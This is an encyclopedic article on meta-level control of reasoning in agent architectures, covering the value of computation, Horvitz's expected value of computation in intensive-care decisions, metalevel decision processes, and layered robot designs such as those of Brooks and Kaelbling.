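# Explicit and implicit meta-level control of reasoning in agent architectures

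## What does it mean for an agent to control its own reasoning?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Most agents reason before they act, for example by searching for a route or comparing plans. Because time and computing power are limited, something in the agent's design has to determine which reasoning steps it takes and when it stops reasoning and acts. Researchers call this meta-level control. It is part of metareasoning, the wider study of reasoning about reasoning. The problem goes back to work by the economist Herbert Simon and the statistician I. J. Good in the 1940s and 1950s. AI researchers began studying it intensively in the late 1980s, when they wanted robots and planning programs to cope with surroundings that changed while the machine was reasoning. The problem has since returned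 with language-model agents, which may make hundreds of model calls on a single problem.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) illustrate the problem with an imaginary robot, Rosie, that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has several jobs waiting, and the first is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Picture tubes burn out regularly, so Rosie decides to replace the tube and brings a new one. On arrival, Rosie finds something unexpected and can either replace the tube as planned or stop to reconsider.

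In one version of the story, someone has turned the contrast off, and a little thought leads to a far cheaper repair. In another, the old tube can be repaired. Rosie works through a complicated comparison of repair and replacement and finds that repair is slightly better, but the gain is too small to justify the deliberation. In a third, the old tube is likely to fail again soon, so after deliberating, Rosie does what it was going to do anyway. Rosie reasons correctly in every version, but the reasoning isn't always worth doing, and the robot has to decide whether to do it before knowing the result.

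In many settings, unlike the case of the broken terminal, the world changes while an agent deliberates. Bratman and colleagues point out that the longer the agent deliberates, the greater the chance that some change will undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from.

### Why expected utility is not enough

On the standard account of rational choice, an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of a choice *c* is the utility of each possible outcome *o*, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses *c*. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, write it as

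$$EU(c) = \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid c)\,U(o)$$

where *O* is the set of all possible outcomes. For Rosie the choices would be replacing the tube, repairing it or turning up the contrast, and the formula ranks them once the probabilities and utilities are in hand. It contains no term for the work of finding those numbers and adding them up. In effect that work is free, and an agent for which calculation is free should always finish calculating.

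The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes a 1967 passage in which Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, imagines a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so decision theory requires the person to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

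An obvious fix is to make thinking one of the options, so that Rosie compares "replace the tube now" with "think for another minute, then act". This works in principle, but to score the thinking option, the robot has to estimate what it would learn by thinking, and making that estimate also takes time.

Sometimes thinking is clearly the worse choice. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Doyle (1992) considers an agent that can either calculate the best option or toss a coin. With unlimited time, tossing the coin is irrational because it will sometimes give the wrong answer. But if the calculation takes longer than the time available, and a late answer is worth as little as a wrong one, tossing the coin is rational because it has the higher expected utility.

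Simon and Good dealt differently with the fact that thinking takes time and effort. Simon proposed *satisficing*, in which the agent goes through its options and takes the first one that meets a preset threshold, its aspiration level. One of his examples was chess, where an exact calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Good kept the idea of maximising. His *type II rationality* means maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation, which type I rationality ignores. Satisficing is a procedure that an agent can actually run, and its results depend on the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the agent accepts poor options, and if it is too high, the agent keeps searching. Type II rationality is a standard for judging procedures and doesn't specify how to meet it. A satisficing agent with a well-chosen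 threshold might meet that standard, and Doyle's coin-tosser does in the right circumstances.

### Object level and meta-level

Schut and Wooldridge use chess to separate two levels of reasoning. Deciding which opening move to make is *object-level* reasoning because it concerns the game, while deciding whether the opening move deserves any thought is *meta-level* reasoning. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, add a ground level below these, where the agent acts. Object-level reasoning controls the agent's actions, and the meta-level controls that reasoning. Information also has to travel upwards, because the meta-level can hardly control a planner well without some record of the planner's performance.

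The simplest case in Cox and Raja is an anytime planner, a program that always has a best plan so far and keeps refining it as it runs. At any moment the agent can execute that plan or let the planner continue. The *default action* is the first step of the current plan, which the agent would take if it stopped reasoning now. The *value of the computation* is the expected improvement from more planning minus the loss from delaying action, and more planning is worthwhile when this value is positive.

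The meta-level is whatever determines which object-level reasoning an agent does and for how long. It can be an elaborate calculation, but it need not involve any reasoning. If a programmer writes "plan for two seconds, then move", a single number in the code sets how long the agent plans, and the agent never considers the choice.

The computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein's main distinction is whether an agent uses an added level of reasoning to decide what to think about while it runs, or follows a stored rule into which its designer compiled those decisions. Under *explicit control*, the agent represents its candidate computations at run time and estimates the value of each before choosing one. Under *implicit control*, also called built-in control, a fixed structure, a rule or a trained policy determines the choice of computation without the agent making such estimates.

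Doyle gives good reasons to prefer built-in control where it works. He distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which an agent reaches by calculating and comparing alternatives, from implicitly rational ones, which are the best available however the agent came by them. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with the same tastes may choose well without much thought. A soldier who dives to the ground at the whistle of a shell loses little, whereas stopping to judge whether the shell is dangerous can be fatal. Doyle advised AI researchers to use explicit calculation only where they could find no implicit procedure that served as well, since the implicit one will usually need less computation.

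Zilberstein also sorts computational work on bounded rationality, the study of rational choice by agents with limited means, into roughly three classes. Some programs reason approximately and accept an answer that is good enough, in the spirit of satisficing. Others use optimal metareasoning, in which the object-level methods may be crude but the meta-level divides time among them as well as possible. The third class aims at *bounded optimality*, running the program that performs best among all those the agent's hardware can run. These classes do not correspond exactly to explicit and implicit control. For example, a designer can work out an optimal division of time in advance and store it as a table, and an agent that consults the table is then under implicit control.

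### Two questions under one label

The labels "explicit" and "implicit" combine two questions that should be kept separate. The architectural question is whether a separate process or model, a *controller*, directs the reasoning or the process doing the work also steers itself. The timing question is whether the agent estimates the value of a computation at run time or a designer or training determined it beforehand.

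Current work on language-model agents shows how easily the two merge. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, uses "explicit" mainly to mean that control is separate from work. In its Meta-Reasoning Agent, a controller decides what the workers do, and the workers carry out the task. Each worker is either a single call to a language model or a coding agent with tools. Suppose the task is a mathematical proof, and the run so far has produced a promising argument with one unverified lemma. The controller first updates a short written account of what the run has established. It then lists possible next steps, such as trying to prove the lemma or starting afresh, and judges which is worth doing with the remaining budget. Finally, it assigns the chosen step to a worker, along with any earlier results the worker needs.

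This design is also explicit in the sense of timing, because the controller weighs its options during the run. A prompted model does this qualitatively, without being trained to predict the value of a computation or asked for an exact optimum. For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a Direct Control Agent with the same workers and the same limit on model calls. This agent picks each action in a single call, given the accumulated history of the run.

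A separate controller can also follow a strategy fixed during training. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes a controller for language models that monitors another model's reasoning and shortens or ends it according to a learned policy. Conversely, an agent can estimate values at run time without a separate controller. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, point to search algorithms with built-in metareasoning, which decide during the search which branches to expand and which to execute. The simplest design, one of the baselines in their experiments, is a planner that spends a fixed share of its time planning and the rest acting.

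| | **The agent estimates the value of a computation at run time** | **Design or training has settled the choice beforehand** |
|---|---|---|
| **A separate controller directs the reasoning** | The Meta-Reasoning Agent of Dahal and colleagues: a controller judges which next step is worth its cost | *MetaCtrl*: a controller shortens or stops a model's reasoning by a learned policy |
| **The reasoning process steers itself** | A tree search that judges which of its own branches deserve more work | A planner that always spends the same share of its time planning |

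Explicit control, as defined above, is the left-hand column, with or without a separate controller. Implicit control is the right-hand column.

Some systems are hard to place in the table. The Direct Control Agent belongs in the bottom row, but its column is uncertain. The model may weigh its options before picking one, but the design does not require an estimate. The controller that Budd and colleagues train for robots is also a borderline case. At each step it chooses between planning and acting, using a neural network trained on 10,000 simulated problems. The network scores each choice, which looks like estimating value at run time. But the network learned what planning is worth during training, and the running agent only applies what was learned. That puts it nearer the right-hand column, though this is debatable.

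These questions are worth separating because their answers involve different trade-offs. A separate controller can treat the planner as a black box, so it can work with many kinds of planner. Control inside the search can deal with individual branches, which Budd and colleagues think is better suited to problems with deadlines, where a branch may expire before the agent can act on it. Estimating at run time takes time at every decision, while a trained policy is quick to consult but depends on training problems that resemble the real ones. An experiment that changes several of these design choices at once cannot show which one made the difference. Dahal and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own comparison, which tests the whole control design and does not isolate the effects of its stages, its compact record of the run or its access to memory.

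### Two worries

Each kind of control invites an objection, and the objections pull in opposite directions.

The worry about built-in control is that a good fixed strategy is hard to specify. Rosie's designer has to write down when the robot should reopen a decision. A rule to reconsider replacing an expensive picture tube whenever an alternative turns up may save money, but it wastes time when the old tube is about to fail anyway. Narrowing the rule reduces this waste but makes the robot more likely to pass over an alternative that would have saved money. Bratman and colleagues conclude that reducing one kind of error raises the risk of the other, and that even a well-designed agent will sometimes make both.

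Choosing how long to plan is harder when delay does more harm in some places than in others. Budd and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a radioactive area and absorbs radiation while it stands still to plan. Designers usually fix the planning time in advance, based on what they know of the robot and its likely tasks. But a planning time long enough for good decisions may be far too long in a heavily contaminated spot. The robot would do better to plan at length where radiation is low and keep moving elsewhere, which a fixed planning time doesn't allow. Training can produce a more flexible strategy, but the designer must then supply a representative set of training problems and choose which features of the planner and the surroundings the controller receives as input.

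Explicit control may only relocate the original problem. An agent that lacked the resources to work out the best action now has to work out the best computation, which may be no easier. Doyle warns that extensive calculation about which inference to draw next can take more time than it saves. As Budd and colleagues formalise it, the problem of choosing computations is larger than the original, because each of its states combines a state of the task with a complete internal state of the planner. They consider it infeasible to solve exactly for each new task. If deciding how to reason is itself reasoning, it also needs control, which could lead to a regress.

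A footnote in Bratman and colleagues' paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that reopens a decision exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change of plan. Deliberation would be pointless for an agent with such perfect control, because the fact that it was about to deliberate would already show that the new option was better. It might as well adopt that option at once.

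## How can an agent calculate what a computation is worth?

An agent can value a computation as it would value a piece of information, by how much it expects to gain from being able to choose differently afterwards. The decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out this value for information in 1966. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson applied Howard's idea to computations in 1968, and Good independently proposed it for controlling search in chess the same year. A chess program built on Good's proposal examines a line of play only if the result might improve its choice of move by enough to justify the effort. If the program will play the same move whatever it finds, the search is worth nothing, even if it reveals a lot about the position.

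The simplest version of the problem is choosing whether to act or think further, as Cox and Raja's anytime planner must. Icard (2023) discusses this choice as "Hamlet's problem" in *Resource Rationality*. An agent with several possible computations must also rank them without knowing their results in advance.

### Computations as actions

*Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) treats computations as actions. At every moment, the agent has a default action, $\alpha$, and a set of computations, $S_1, \dots, S_k$, and it chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Unlike the default action, which changes the world, a computation changes only the agent's internal state. The world keeps changing while the computation runs, however, and the agent may have a different default action when it finishes.

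Schut and Wooldridge illustrate the model with a chief executive whose default is to cut spending. The alternative is to close factories, and the executive can first run a simulation that takes a week. The simulation is worth the difference between what the executive can expect after running it and what cutting spending today would bring. In symbols, the *net value* of computation $S_j$ is

$$V(S_j) = U([S_j]) - U([\alpha])$$

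where the square brackets stand for the state of the world that results.

The first term depends on what happens after the computation. If the simulation settles the matter and the executive acts on it at once, Russell and Wefald call the computation *complete*. Its utility is that of the recommended action, $\alpha_{S_j}$, carried out in the world as it stands a week later. A *partial* computation leads to no immediate action. A rough simulation with equivocal results, for example, may only persuade the executive to run a more detailed one. It matters only through what the executive eventually does, so its utility is an average over every sequence $T$ of further computations that might follow:

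$$U([S_j]) = \sum_T P(T)\,U([\alpha_T, [S_j, T]])$$

Here $P(T)$ is the probability that the agent goes on to run the sequence $T$, and $\alpha_T$ is the action it takes at the end.

The agent then runs the computation with the highest expected net value, recalculates all the values and repeats. When no computation has a positive expected net value, it takes the current default action, which earlier computations may have changed.

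So far the cost of time is hidden inside the utilities. To bring it out, Russell and Wefald define the *intrinsic utility* of an action, $U_I$, as what the action would yield if the agent took it immediately. They then assume that delay lowers this by an amount $TC$ that depends only on the length of the computation, written $|S_j|$. For a complete computation, the net value splits into a benefit and a cost:

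$$V(S_j) = \Delta(S_j) - TC(|S_j|), \qquad \Delta(S_j) = U_I([\alpha_{S_j}]) - U_I([\alpha])$$

The benefit $\Delta$ is how much better the new choice is than the old one, ignoring time. Separating it from the effect of delay is convenient because an agent can estimate each on its own, but this works only if delay lowers the value of every action by the same amount. That is true for a firm that loses a fixed sum every week, but not if delaying the spending cuts does more harm than delaying the factory closures.

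### From true utilities to estimates

These formulas use true utilities, which the agent does not have. An executive who already knew the result of closing the factories would have no reason to simulate it. Russell and Wefald therefore replace each utility with an estimate, the action's expected utility given the evidence *e* from the agent's computations so far. Another computation $S_j$ would add new evidence $e_j$ and so revise the estimates. The agent cannot know $e_j$ beforehand, but it may know how large the revisions tend to be and how often they raise or lower an estimate.

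Suppose there are *n* actions, and write $\mathbf{u} = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ for their estimates after the computation. If $p_j(\mathbf{u})$ is the probability distribution over these future estimates, and $p_{\alpha j}(u)$ is the part of it that concerns the current default, then the expected net value is

$$E[\hat{V}(S_j)] = \int \max(\mathbf{u})\,p_j(\mathbf{u})\,d\mathbf{u} \;-\; \int u\,p_{\alpha j}(u)\,du \;-\; TC(|S_j|)$$

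The first integral is the average value of whichever action looks best after the computation. The second is the average value of keeping the current default action. The difference between them is the computation's expected benefit.

An agent or its designer usually gets the distributions from statistics on how earlier computations of the same kind changed the estimates. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell (1990) used statistics from the board game Othello on the relative value of the best position one move further on. From their mean and standard deviation, he derived a distribution for any single position the program had yet to evaluate. Even explicit control therefore depends on work done in advance, because the agent calculates the value of a computation at run time from distributions measured earlier. If the present problem is unlike the ones behind the statistics,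 the calculated values will be wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose the default action is worth 10 and the agent estimates an alternative at 8. One computation is available. It will revise the estimate of the alternative to 14 with probability 0.25 or to 6 with probability 0.75, and will leave the default at 10.

| **Revised estimate of the alternative** | **Probability** | **What the agent then does** | **Gain over the default** |
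|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.25 | Switches to the alternative | 4 |
| 6 | 0.75 | Keeps the default | 0 |

After the computation, the best action is worth 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11 on average. The default is worth 10, so the expected benefit is 1. If the lost time is worth 0.4, the computation's net value is 0.6 and the agent should run it. If the lost time is worth 1.5, the net value is −0.5 and the agent should take the default now.

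The alternative's estimated value after the computation is, on average, still 8, since 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 6 = 8. An agent that expected its estimate to rise would have reason to raise it already. The computation can still be useful because the agent switches to the alternative only if the new estimate is high enough. If the estimate rises to 14, the agent switches and gains 4. If it falls to 6, the agent keeps its current choice and loses only the time spent computing.

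The spread of possible results therefore matters more than their average. A computation that moved the alternative's estimated value to 9 or 7 would have no benefit, because the agent would keep the default either way. Russell calls a position in a game tree irrelevant when no change in its value could alter which move looks best, and his program discards such positions without searching them.

Thinking about the default can also be worthwhile. Suppose a different computation would revise the default's estimated value to 14 or 6 with equal probability and leave the alternative's at 8. Half the time, the estimate would fall to 6 and the agent would switch to the alternative, gaining 2. The expected benefit is again 1, although this computation can change the agent's choice only by lowering its estimate of the default.

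### The expected value of computation in medicine

At about the same time as Russell and Wefald, Eric Horvitz was developing a similar calculation at Stanford for medical decisions. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) proposed weighing the benefits of more computation against the disadvantages of acting on a partial result. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) defined the *expected value of computation* (EVC) as the net change in an agent's expected utility from spending more time computing.

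Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and a computer assistant has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If doctors ventilate her needlessly, weaning her off may take a long time and expose her to pneumonia. If she needs the ventilator and doctors delay, she risks cardiac arrest. Ventilation is the better choice once the probability of respiratory failure exceeds a threshold, *p*\*, at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. For instance, if leaving a real failure untreated were four times as bad as ventilating needlessly, *p*\* would be 0.2.

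The assistant gets this probability from a belief network, a graph of medical propositions and the probabilistic links between them. Exact inference in a large network can take far too long. Horvitz and colleagues write φ for the probability that the program would report if it had time to finish. Until then the program has only a distribution over φ, and if it must act, it should act on the mean of that distribution, ⟨φ⟩. Thinking for a further time *t* would move the mean from ⟨φ₀⟩ to some new value ⟨φₜ⟩. With *D* standing for the decision to treat or not, the value of doing so is

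$$EVC(t) = E\Big[\max_D u(D, \langle\phi_t\rangle, t)\Big] - \max_D u(D, \langle\phi_0\rangle)$$

Like Russell and Wefald's formula, this subtracts the utility of the best decision now from the expected utility of the best decision later. When EVC(*t*) is zero or less for every *t*, the program should stop and give its recommendation. Horvitz and colleagues also define the value of *perfect* computation, which is the value of learning φ instantly and without using any resources.

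Horvitz and colleagues put time directly into the utility of the decision, which is more realistic than using a single time cost. The benefit of ventilating a patient in respiratory failure shrinks with every minute of waiting, while a patient who doesn't need the ventilator loses nothing by the delay. The harm from thinking longer therefore depends on the patient's true condition, which the program is still inferring, and the threshold *p*\* shifts as time passes. Russell and Wefald's split into a benefit and a fixed time cost would not fit this case.

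The test used a 37-node network representing intensive-care physiology. An algorithm called bounded conditioning divided the inference into 144 simpler problems and solved them in order of expected contribution, largest first. After each one, it gave upper and lower bounds on the final probability. Each subproblem took about 12 seconds on the hardware of the day, so all 144 would have taken nearly half an hour. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved roughly every 36 seconds. From this rate, the program could predict how tight the bounds would be after another minute and so estimate what that minute was worth. If both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold *p*\* and delay will not move the threshold past them, more inference has no benefit because it cannot change the recommendation.

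In sample cases, the bounds were enough to settle the decision well before inference was complete. Horvitz and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They ran the cases on a model of physiology, not on patients, and added one piece of evidence at a time. The results support the claim that inference can provide most of its value early, at least when the decision is between two treatments and depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold.

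Horvitz built the method into a program named Protos, which alternates between inference and checks on the value of continuing. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes three ways a run can end. Protos may act at once if no inference is worth the delay. It may stop partway and recommend the action that looks best, or continue until it proves that one action is better than the rest.

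In his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) tried Protos on further decisions in critical care. One concerned a patient whose symptoms could mean either failure of the heart's left ventricle or low blood volume. In that model, the benefit of treating heart failure decayed ten times as fast with delay as the benefit of treating low blood volume. Horvitz concluded that it can be worth using some valuable computing time to decide how to solve a problem. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, a 1995 paper on theorem proving, applied the approach to a prover's changing belief that a proposition is true.

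### When one step is not enough

An agent that used Russell and Wefald's full definition would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow the next one. There are far too many, so Russell and Wefald make two simplifying assumptions. Under the *meta-greedy assumption*, the agent compares only single steps and runs the one that appears to have the highest immediate benefit. Under the *single-step assumption*, it values each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards. Together these give *myopic* control, and the worked example above used both.

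Myopic control can fail badly. Suppose the default is again valued at 10 and the alternative at 8, but each computation moves the estimate of the alternative up or down by 1.5 with equal probability. One step takes the estimate to 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so the agent would keep the default either way, and the step has no benefit. A myopic agent will therefore take the default without computing if the step uses any time or other resources.

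Two steps, however, take the estimate to 11 with probability 0.25, and the agent would then switch and gain 1, so the expected benefit of the pair is 0.25. If each step subtracts 0.1 from the benefit, running both subtracts 0.2 and leaves a net value of 0.05. The agent does better if it runs the second step only when the first raises the estimate. This plan has the same expected benefit but uses 1.5 steps on average, so it subtracts 0.15 and leaves a net value of 0.10. The myopic agent misses this gain because it never takes the first step, although it would correctly take the second if the estimate were already 9.5.

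Russell and Wefald showed in their earlier paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general", although an Othello program that relied on it still beat a standard search while examining far fewer positions. Horvitz's stopping rule partly avoids this problem because it requires the program to check every length of further thinking before it stops. In this example, a program that checked a block of two steps would find the net value of 0.05 and continue. It would still undervalue thinking, because a fixed block leaves out the option of stopping after a bad first result.

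The full value of a step therefore depends on what the agent would do after each possible result. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway et al., 2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from running it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole optimal sequence. The paper's method learns to approximate this value. To use the definition, an agent must work out what "continuing optimally" means.

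### Deliberation as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Hay and colleagues apply it to the agent's own deliberation, in what they call a metalevel decision problem. A state *s* is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far. In each state the agent can run another computation or choose a special action, written ⊥, which means "stop and act". Every computation has a reward of −*c*, its cost. Stopping has a reward of

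$$R(s, \bot) = \max_i \mu_i(s)$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected utility of action *i* given the results in *s*. A *policy* is a rule that picks a computation or a stop in every state. Hay and colleagues prove that the value of a policy π has a simple form:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\Big[-cN + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\Big]$$

Here *N* is the number of computations the policy runs before it stops, and $S_N$ is the state in which it stops. The best policy maximizes the value of the final decision minus the total penalty for the computations.

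For a small problem, the agent can find that policy by working backwards. In the example with steps of 1.5, suppose the agent can take at most two steps, each of which lowers the payoff by 0.1. At 9.5, stopping is worth 10 and one more step is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 10.4, so the agent should continue. At 6.5, the remaining step cannot help, so the agent should stop with 10. The first step is therefore worth 0.5 × 10.4 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 10.1, more than the 10 from taking the default immediately.

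Hay and colleagues prove that a myopic agent may stop computing too early but never continues too long, because whenever the myopic policy runs a computation, the optimal policy would run one too, though perhaps a different one. They also show that if the myopic policy would stop in the current state and in every state the agent could reach from there, the optimal policy stops as well. The example doesn't meet this condition because the myopic policy would continue from 9.5.

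### How long can optimal deliberation last?

Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by *c*. A rational agent therefore loses no more utility to computation than perfect information would gain it, on average though not necessarily in every case. Suppose that 14 and 6 in the first worked example were the alternative's possible true utilities. Perfect information would then be worth 1, and with *c* = 0.4 the agent would perform at most 2.5 computations on average.

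In a single run, however, the number of computations may have no limit. Hay and colleagues consider one action that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second action repeatedly to learn which rate is correct. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the agent should continue while that difference is −1, 0 or 1. A success followed by a failure returns the difference to 0, where it began, so the agent has the same reasons to continue as before. The penalties already incurred are no reason to stop, because stopping will not recover them. The optimal policy still stops eventually with probability one, and long runs rapidly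 become less likely as their length increases.

Some problems do have a firm limit on how many simulations the optimal policy runs. If one action has a known chance of success λ, and the other's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the limit is λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3, where *c* is the cost of each simulation. This is never more than 1/(4*c*) − 3, or 22 simulations when *c* is 0.01. A program can then calculate the optimal policy exactly, in time proportional to 1/*c*². Hay and colleagues suggest doing so when each simulation has a high cost or the decision is critical.

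### Why computations cannot be ranked one action at a time

Hay and colleagues show by example that an agent can't guide its deliberation by scoring how much each action deserves further thought, using only what it knows about that action, and then examining the one with the highest score. This convenient method is optimal for some *bandit problems*, in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play next.

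In one example, action A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and action B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. The agent also has a fallback whose value it knows, and learning the true value of A or B reduces its utility by 0.2. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent favours B, which is worth 1 on average. Checking B wouldn't change that choice, because even at 0.25 B would beat the fallback and A's average of 0. Checking A is more useful because A might turn out to be worth 1.5. If the fallback is worth 1, B becomes the better action to check, even though the possible values of A and B are the same, because the agent could switch to the fallback and gain 0.75 if B turned out to be worth 0.25.

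Hay and colleagues prove that, for any state of the agent's knowledge, more computation is worthwhile if the fallback's value lies within a certain range, and the agent should otherwise stop. If such a range exists, it includes the expected value of the agent's current best action, so computation is most likely to be worthwhile when the options are close in value.

The difference from slot machines matters in practice because many game-playing programs use a bandit rule to choose what to simulate. Monte Carlo tree search evaluates moves by playing out random continuations, and its widely used variant UCT picks those continuations as a gambler would pick machines. But a gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, whereas simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues therefore think bandit rules give too few simulations to moves that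 currently look poor. The rules also don't specify when to stop, since their designers assumed an endless series of trials.

### Looking further ahead

Hay and colleagues propose a *blinkered* policy, a compromise between myopic control and the full solution. It considers any number of future computations, as long as they all concern the same action. It can therefore solve the example with steps of 1.5, where both steps revise the same alternative. It can still undervalue a computation that is useful only if the agent then examines a different action. When computations are independent across actions, the agent can solve a separate small problem for each action, and the blinkered value of any computation always lies between its myopic and optimal values.

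Hay and colleagues tested the policies on problems with 25 actions, each with an unknown chance of success, using a wide range of penalties per simulation. They measured the loss compared with choosing the best action at once, including the penalties for simulating. The blinkered policy clearly did best. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty per simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1, a standard bandit rule, did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule added, so its choice of what to simulate also contributed to its loss.

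For the many applications where an agent has no distributions to start from, Hay and colleagues use the results so far to derive upper limits on the value of further simulations, without assuming any particular distribution. They used these limits in Pachi, a strong Go-playing program, to decide which moves to simulate and when to stop. Deeper in the search, the program still used UCT. It could use simulations saved on an easy move for later moves. Against ordinary UCT on a 9×9 board, the modified program won 64% of games when each side had 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was greatest with an intermediate number of simulations. Stopping early led to poor moves when there were few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when there were very many.

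The Go result supports the approach but doesn't show that the program calculated the value of its computations accurately. The program used upper limits on those values, and Hay and colleagues chose the stopping threshold by testing several to see which won the most games. The gain also came from both choosing simulations better and using the budget better over a whole game.

Researchers still use the decision process to define ideal deliberation, including for language models. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) formalises psychological theories of metacognition for language-model reasoning. It uses the decision process for planning because the value of exploring one branch depends on which others the agent will explore later. The process is usually much harder to solve than to define. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies use greedy or approximate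 solutions or small sets of states. The paper introduces methods that handle substantially larger sets, for agents that learn about uncertain rewards as they act.

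## How can an architecture limit reasoning without calculating its value?

An agent that estimates the value of its computations spends time on the estimates. A designer can avoid this by building the limits on reasoning into the agent's structure. The most thorough designs of this kind came from robotics in the mid-1980s. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers at the time thought a mobile robot should have separate sensing, planning and execution systems. The new designs took the planner out of this chain so the robot could react without waiting for a plan.

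### Layers that run all the time

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided a robot's control system into layers by behaviour. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it explore by heading for distant places that look reachable. Brooks planned five more layers, the highest of which would reason about how objects behave. When the paper appeared, the bottom two layers were working and the third was partly built.

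Each layer consists of small modules that run simultaneously, without central control, and exchange messages over fixed connections. In the bottom layer, one module turns the readings of twelve sonar sensors into a map of nearby obstacles, and another halts the robot if something is directly ahead. Two more treat every obstacle as a repelling force and turn the robot away when the total force becomes large. The wandering layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds. Its Avoid module adjusts that heading to avoid obstacles and sends the result to the bottom layer, where it replaces the simpler command to turn away, which Brooks calls *suppression*.

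Most modules don't need to choose between computations, because they all run continually and the wiring determines which result reaches the motors. If a higher layer is slow, the lower layers' commands still reach them, so the robot always has a default action.

To look for a new place to explore, the robot has to stay still while it takes and processes its readings. A module called Whenlook starts this search whenever the robot has been idle for a few seconds, and blocks wandering until the search ends. A timer therefore controls when the robot does this reasoning, without any estimate of the search's value.

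The timer also freed the robot when it got stuck. Faulty sonar readings sometimes led it to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove towards the goal until the wall's repulsion nearly balanced the goal's attraction, and then it stopped, because Avoid ignores very small movements. After a few idle seconds, Whenlook started a new search. The robot recovered without any module detecting that the goal was unreachable. The rule does not prevent the next search from picking another goal behind a wall.

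Brooks's robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although people near it took care to move slowly. Two people could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives. This is good evidence that wired-in control can keep a robot safe in real time, but little evidence about tasks that require comparing plans, since Brooks had not yet built the layers for those.

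### Goals compiled into a circuit

Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, kept explicit goals but moved the reasoning about them to compile time. In Kaelbling's language, Gapps, a programmer writes the agent's main goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. A compiler turns these into the description of a circuit that produces an action on every cycle within a fixed time. The circuit tests a list of conditions and outputs the action attached to the first one that is true. The compiler orders the tests arbitrarily unless the programmer has ranked the goals.

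One example is a robot with three goals, in order of priority: not to crash, to get a block into a certain room, and not to bother people. Normally it pushes the block in silence. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it gives up its lowest-priority goal and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is clear of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler did all the reasoning about priorities beforehand, so the running robot only checks conditions.

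The approach relies on an unusual definition of knowledge. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines what a machine knows by the correlation between its state and its surroundings. If a signal in the machine is on only when there is an obstacle ahead, the machine knows about the obstacle whenever the signal is on. It doesn't need to store the sentence "there is an obstacle ahead" or derive it from other sentences. A designer can therefore describe the machine in terms of knowledge and goals even though the machine doesn't reason with either.

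In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990) compare this approach with Brooks's layers. They grant that layers let a designer concentrate on the perception and action that one behaviour requires, but object that this encourages very specific behaviours, whereas complex activity needs parts that combine freely. They prefer to separate perception from action so that many behaviours can use the same information.

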